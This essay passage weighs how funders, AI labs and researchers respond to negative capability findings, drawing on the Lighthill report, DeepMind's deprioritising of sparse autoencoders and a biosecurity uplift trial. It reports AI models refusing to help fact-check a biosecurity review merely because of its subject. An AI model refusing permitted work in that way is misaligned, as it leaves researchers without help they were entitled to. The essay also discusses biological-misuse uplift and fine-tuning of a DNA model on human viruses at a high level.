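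Lighthill found respectable progress in automating specific tasks and in using computers to study the brain, though less than researchers had hoped. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect these two areas, mostly on general-purpose robots, and he doubted whether AI was a single field at all. His main explanation for the disappointing results was the "combinatorial explosion": as a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of combinations it may have to consider rises so fast that a better computer hardly helps. On machine translation, he relied on the 1966 American review and wrote that nothing since had undermined its conclusion, but by then the US government was funding very little research that could have challenged it.

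In *Brain boxes*, Royal Society archivist Bushell (2025) reports that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. A later introduction to the Lighthill report describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. Some research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only in September 1982.

Historians attribute some of this to causes other than the report's evidence. Bushell describes a department at Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, that had already lost a senior scientist and was quarrelling over administration and access to computers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave Lighthill some initial direction, although it presented his report as independent. Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. In 1982, Lighthill claimed that his report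 had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by prompting the university to reorganise it. He was not a neutral judge, but his claim illustrates how a cut can also end a bad arrangement.

Lighthill did best when he gave a judgement a time frame. He wrote that the 1970s were the wrong decade to start building computer tutors that converse in ordinary language, which seems right. He also wrote, without giving a time frame, that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", but computers now read handwriting routinely.

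A negative capability finding is narrower than Lighthill's survey and easier to check. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, complained that Lighthill listed many authors he had consulted but cited no specific papers. The Active Site trial tested named models and produced counts and notebooks that other researchers could reanalyse. But a funder who closes a programme because of such a trial is, like Lighthill, judging what a field will need in ten years, using evidence about a few existing systems.

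### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A more recent decision, about *sparse autoencoders*, was easier to reverse. These are tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will match something a person can recognise.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in user requests unlike those used in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity. Because of this and related work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

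Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that simple methods did as well in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, but said they could not rule out that the tool is useful for other tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent evidence. A reply, *Position* (2025), argues that the negative results all concern acting on known concepts, and that the tool is still promising for discovering unknown ones. It accepts that some people will consider acting on known concepts more important.

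A negative result is stronger evidence when the testers hoped for a positive one. Members of the second team write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but their promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong simple method to compare with. They had every reason to get the best out of SAEs, so their failure is fairly convincing. A company that tests its own model for a dangerous ability would prefer to find nothing, so it has less reason to keep trying.

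The DeepMind team also had an alternative that needed few resources and worked better, so it could drop one method and keep the goal. A funder who stops funding defences against a danger may have nothing to replace them with.

### What people recommended after the Active Site trial

The main published responses to the trial are calls for more research. In the account that METR published, Righetti calls for repeated trials, pilot studies of experts now, and companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. He also wants the field to spend less time proving that current models are safe and more time learning how to tell whether future models are dangerous. Righetti helped to run the trial, and the post advertises jobs at Active Site, so he may be somewhat biased in favor of trials. His advice on safeguards is harder to attribute to that bias, since people who run trials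 gain nothing from it.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review the wider evidence and conclude that AI does give uplift, but mainly on digital tasks. They think people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, so they recommend that studies report uplift separately for each group of users. They also want studies to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

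Researchers can measure the stages separately without recruiting more people, because the same participants go through all of them. Measuring the effect separately for each type of user requires many more participants. If researchers divide 300 people equally among novices, graduates and experts, each group has only 50 people with AI and 50 without. Each comparison then has a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, but less than a one in three chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%. Researchers would need fewer experts if they gave each one a task with AI and a comparable task without it, in random order, because differences in skill between experts would then matter much less.

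### Is the evidence too thin for such a high priority?

Companies and funders give high priority to biological risks from AI, but a 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, gives some reason to question this. It examined research on whether chatbots would help people find information and plan an attack, and whether specialised biological design tools would help them make something new. It found that the studies were at an early stage, often speculative and limited in their methods. The review concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk and called for more rigorous work on future ones.

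The early alarm rested on very little evidence. Chan and colleagues trace it to a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots suggested candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour. Later controlled studies by OpenAI and RAND found no significant uplift. The Active Site trial was a much better test of laboratory work, and its main result was also negative, so critics have more support on physical tasks now than in 2024.

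Evidence from other tasks points to greater AI capability. Novices did far better on computer-based biology problems when they had AI, and Anthropic now says that one of its models could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Design tools have also advanced. Chan and colleagues describe a project that used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. They add that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish.

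The criticism of weak studies also applies to the reassuring ones, since the conclusion of "no immediate risk" depended on the same immature research as the warnings. Thin evidence is therefore a better reason to shift biology funding towards measurement than to move it out of the field. But if well-run trials of experienced people using current models also found no benefit, the critics would be largely right, and the threat should lose much of its priority.

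### A lab has two dates to set

Righetti separates two questions for AI companies: when to start developing a safeguard, and when it has to work reliably. A negative finding is much more relevant to the second.

Suppose a lab needs six months to build a filter for dangerous questions, and a perfectly reliable trial has just shown that no model has the feared capability. Suppose also that the capability has a 50% chance of arriving within a year. If the lab starts building today, the chance that the capability arrives before the filter is ready is 29%. If the lab first waits six months for another trial, that chance rises to 50%. With a 20% yearly chance of arrival, the figures are 11% and 20%. Even an excellent negative result is therefore a poor reason to delay building the filter, unless the lab can build it quickly or has good grounds to expect slow progress.

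Switching on a filter can also block legitimate work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model Turner tried refused because of the subject, so Turner checked the paper by hand. As long as the danger is unlikely, a company has a good reason to avoid blocking such work.

Righetti still argues for using filters early, because stress tests and customers' complaints help developers reduce the number of harmless questions a filter refuses. A company could get much of that benefit with less disruption to users by running the filter silently at first and recording what it would have blocked, though neither Righetti nor Turner proposes this. The company could then switch the filter on for the most dangerous questions, and extend it if the evidence of danger grew.

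A company also needs different evidence for the two dates. If a new model passed a cheap test, such as choosing the right pieces of DNA, that would be enough to start the work. Before imposing a strict filter on everyone, the company might want a trial with people, or at least several tests that no longer rule out the danger. It should write down both triggers before it sees the results.

A company loses this flexibility once anyone can download its model's weights. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers then trained the model further on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity. Before releasing weights, a company has to finish and test its safeguards. It also has to test what the model can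 do after further training, since a negative finding about the released version may not hold for modified versions.

### A funder can move new grants first

A funder can usually shrink a programme without cancelling any grants. Suppose the $3 million biology budget from the earlier example consists of three-year grants, with $1 million of yearly spending up for renewal each year. The funder can cut the budget to $2.2 million by declining to renew 40% of the expiring grants two years in a row. If a new model revives the worry after the first year, the funder will have moved only $400,000.

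It also makes sense for a funder to award the new grants in other fields before the old ones run out, and to pay for the overlap from reserves. New projects need months to hire, while an experienced biology team stays productive until its grant ends. The overlap also gives the funder time to see whether the other fields can use the money well.

Funders can pay for measurement too. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, ran a call for proposals until April 2025 for better tests of AI capabilities, with grants expected to range from $200,000 to $5 million. It wanted tests so demanding that a high score would be compelling evidence of serious danger, and tests that could rule danger out. It also asked whether cheap tests could predict the results of expensive ones, which would help funders decide when a trial is worth its cost. Its priorities for new benchmarks included automated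 AI research and hacking. Biology wasn't on the list, but applicants could propose other dangers if they had a specific threat model.

An earlier call, in 2023, showed that such spending can be useful but soon needs renewing. The British and American AI safety institutes used benchmarks it funded, including LAB-Bench, to test models before release. By the time of the second call, a model had matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

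A foundation with $3 million a year for biology can't pay for a trial like Active Site's every six months. Righetti suggests that AI companies could contribute to a common fund, or that government institutes could run the trials. A common fund would limit any one company's influence, but the companies would all still prefer a reassuring result. A small foundation might do the most good by paying for the parts that companies have the least reason to want, such as a comparison group with expert tutors or an independent reanalysis of the notebooks.

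### Researchers who all read the same paper

A researcher can't easily move a quarter of a career to another field. Suppose a year of work in biology used to be worth as much as a year in hacking, and a negative finding reduces the biology year to two thirds of that value. A biology researcher should move only if they would be at least two thirds as productive in the new field as in biology. If retraining takes one of the next five years, they would need to be at least 83% as productive in the other four.

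A software engineer who builds automated tests could probably make that move. A virologist who has learned to run trials with novices probably couldn't, and would do better to move within biology, for example to trials with experts or specialised design tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools. Of the tools it assessed in detail and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

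The right choice also depends on what colleagues do. Suppose 100 people work on a threat and it would now be best if 80 stayed. If they all have similar skills and reason in the same way from the same paper, they will all stay or all leave. If each independently had a 20% chance of leaving, between 72 and 88 would remain about 95% of the time. Nobody should choose a career at random, but differences between people can also lead some to leave while most stay. The people with the most portable skills can go first, along with those whose contracts are ending, and some new students can choose other topics.

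Researchers can make this easier by telling one another what they plan to do. They should also avoid treating departures as new evidence, since ten colleagues who left because of one trial have added nothing to its findings.

Funders can overshoot together in the same way. Suppose ten funders each give $3 million to a field, and a negative finding lowers the ideal total from $30 million to $22 million. If each funder cuts its grants by 27%, the total falls to about $22 million. But a funder that looks only at the total will see an $8 million excess and may withdraw its entire $3 million, and if all ten do that, the field loses all of this funding.

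Out-of-date figures can also make funders overcorrect. Suppose that every year all ten funders adjust their grants in proportion to bring the total to $22 million, but their figures for total spending are a year old. In the first year they cut the total from $30 million to $22 million. In the second, their figures still show $30 million, so they cut again, to about $16 million. The total stays there for a year, returns to $22 million, climbs back to $30 million, and later falls again. Funders can avoid this by publishing their planned grants as well as their past ones. A rule registered in advance, like the one set out earlier, would also let other funders anticipate a cut.

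The published responses to the Active Site trial show no such rush out of the field. But most people who write them already work on AI and biology, and students who choose another subject don't publish their reasons. After 1966, the embarrassment attached to machine translation may have deterred newcomers as much as the lack of grants did.
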